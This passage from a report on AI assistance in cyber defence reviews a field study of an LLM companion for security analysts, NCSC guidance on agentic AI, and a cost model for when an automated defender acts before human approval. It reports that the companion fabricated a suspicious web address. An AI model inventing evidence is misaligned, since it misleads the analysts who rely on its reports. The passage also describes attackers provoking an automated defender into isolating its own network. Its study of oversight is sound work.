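| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | about 15 minutes, or up to an hour for an unfamiliar ticket |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved these analysts 30% to 50% of their time. The table only loosely supports this estimate. A2's figures are consistent with a saving of anywhere from 1% to 50%, and A5 was slower with the companion if most of those tickets were routine. The recorded times include time analysts spent on other things, which makes the companion look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked ones that suited it. The centre had no record of how long tickets took without it.

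When the researchers asked what would increase trust in the companion, A3 wanted to "see the pathway" to its conclusion. The finished interface shows each step of the model's written reasoning, every lookup and the raw response. At first the companion reported its lookups only as text, which analysts were reluctant to rely on, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. The biggest rise in use came after a simpler change, when the researchers made the software attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted.

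Analysts used the companion on only three tickets in the four weeks before the change, but on 47.9% of the centre's tickets in the last four weeks of the study. After the change, 90% of their reports kept at least some of the screenshots. The screenshots may not explain the whole increase, because analysts were also getting used to the companion and rewriting its instructions to suit themselves.

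A screenshot lets an analyst confirm a fact at a glance, because the software captures it directly from the source and the text-only model cannot invent it. It does not explain the model's reasoning, so the analyst cannot tell from it whether the fact led to the conclusion. For a learned defender, the equivalent would be the original sensor record, displayed beside any SHAP chart. An operator could then see at once whether the alert was real, but would still have to judge whether it justified a Restore.

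The analysts reused at least part of the companion's text in 91% of reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. Of the 40 alerts it labelled uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved a tunnelling service that students often run on their own devices, a fact the analysts knew but the companion lacked. In another case the companion fabricated a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

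Banstola and colleagues find this vigilance reassuring about over-reliance, but their counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the companion's verdicts that an alert was harmless. These verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody independently rechecked them, so a threat that both the companion and the analyst missed would appear in the records as a correct verdict. This kind of error also became more common with AI advice in the phishing trial.

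The study is much stronger on workflow and adoption. It followed real tickets and compared the companion's drafts with the reports that analysts signed. To test whether screenshots help people catch errors, the researchers would have needed to include some tickets with known answers and withhold the screenshots at random. They considered controlled experiments infeasible in a working centre.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's position

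The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supports the use of AI agents in defence, with reservations. Its September 2026 blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers but can still do much to benefit from it. The author, Dave Chismon, cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and "all defensive problems are political problems".

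The technical step of restoring a payroll server may take minutes, but it affects staff who had no part in the decision, so the organisation has to agree in advance who may order it. A SHAP chart can help show why a defender chose to restore the server, but it cannot show whether the defender had the authority to do so.

The NCSC also contributed to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from agencies in five countries. It covers AI agents in general and lists risks including excessive privileges, unexpected behaviour and unclear accountability. According to Information Security Buzz, it advises starting with low-risk uses, keeping strong human oversight and putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* also warns that problems are harder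 to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

The NCSC nevertheless plans to build such agents. Its *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme for agentic detection, analysis and response. The programme's requirements include "reliable and explainable AI" that organisations can use confidently in production, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. This makes explanation an official goal but does not specify what an explanation has to achieve.

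### When there is no time to ask

Some attacks leave no time for an operator to approve a response. Lohn and colleagues give the example of HermeticWiper, malicious software that Russia used against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. It made computers unusable by deleting software they need to start up. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and published ways to recognise it, but the attackers were already inside the networks. An operator who needed ten minutes to study an explanation could have lost the machine before deciding.

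The choice between asking first and acting first depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that an alert has probability p of being a real intrusion, and that a person takes r minutes to review it. If the defender waits for approval, the expected loss is

p × h × r

where h is the harm an intruder does per minute. If the defender acts first and the person reverses the action after a false alarm, the expected loss is

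(1 − p) × (k × r + u)

Here k is the disruption per minute and u is the damage that reversing the action cannot repair. The formulas assume that the action stops the intruder immediately and that the reviewer is always right.

With invented values of p = 0.3, r = 10, h = 5 and k = 1, waiting loses 15 points on average. Blocking a connection immediately loses 7, because a person can fully undo the block, so u is zero. Immediately wiping a machine that holds unsaved work worth 50 points loses 42. The defender should therefore block the connection at once but ask before wiping the machine, even though the evidence is the same.

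An explanation can shorten the disruption from a needless block, though it comes too late to prevent the block. If it helps the reviewer recognise the false alarm in four minutes instead of ten, the expected loss falls from 7 points to 2.8. But a misleading explanation might lead the reviewer to leave a healthy machine cut off or reconnect an infected one. Researchers who test explanations for this purpose should therefore measure how quickly and accurately people reverse bad actions, as well as how often they would have refused permission.

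Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. An operator can reconnect an isolated machine in seconds, but if that machine controls a ship's propulsion, even a short interruption could cause lasting damage. An attacker could also trigger false alerts to make an automated defender cut off its own network. Organisations can reduce both risks by deciding beforehand which machines the defender must never isolate without a person's approval, and how many it may isolate before it has to call a person.

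Not every decision is this urgent. Lohn and colleagues note that large file transfers take time, and that even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. A defender could also slow the network during an attack to give people time to think. In many incidents, the defender could apply a reversible block within seconds and leave the Restore decision to an operator, who would have time to check the sensor records before anything was wiped.
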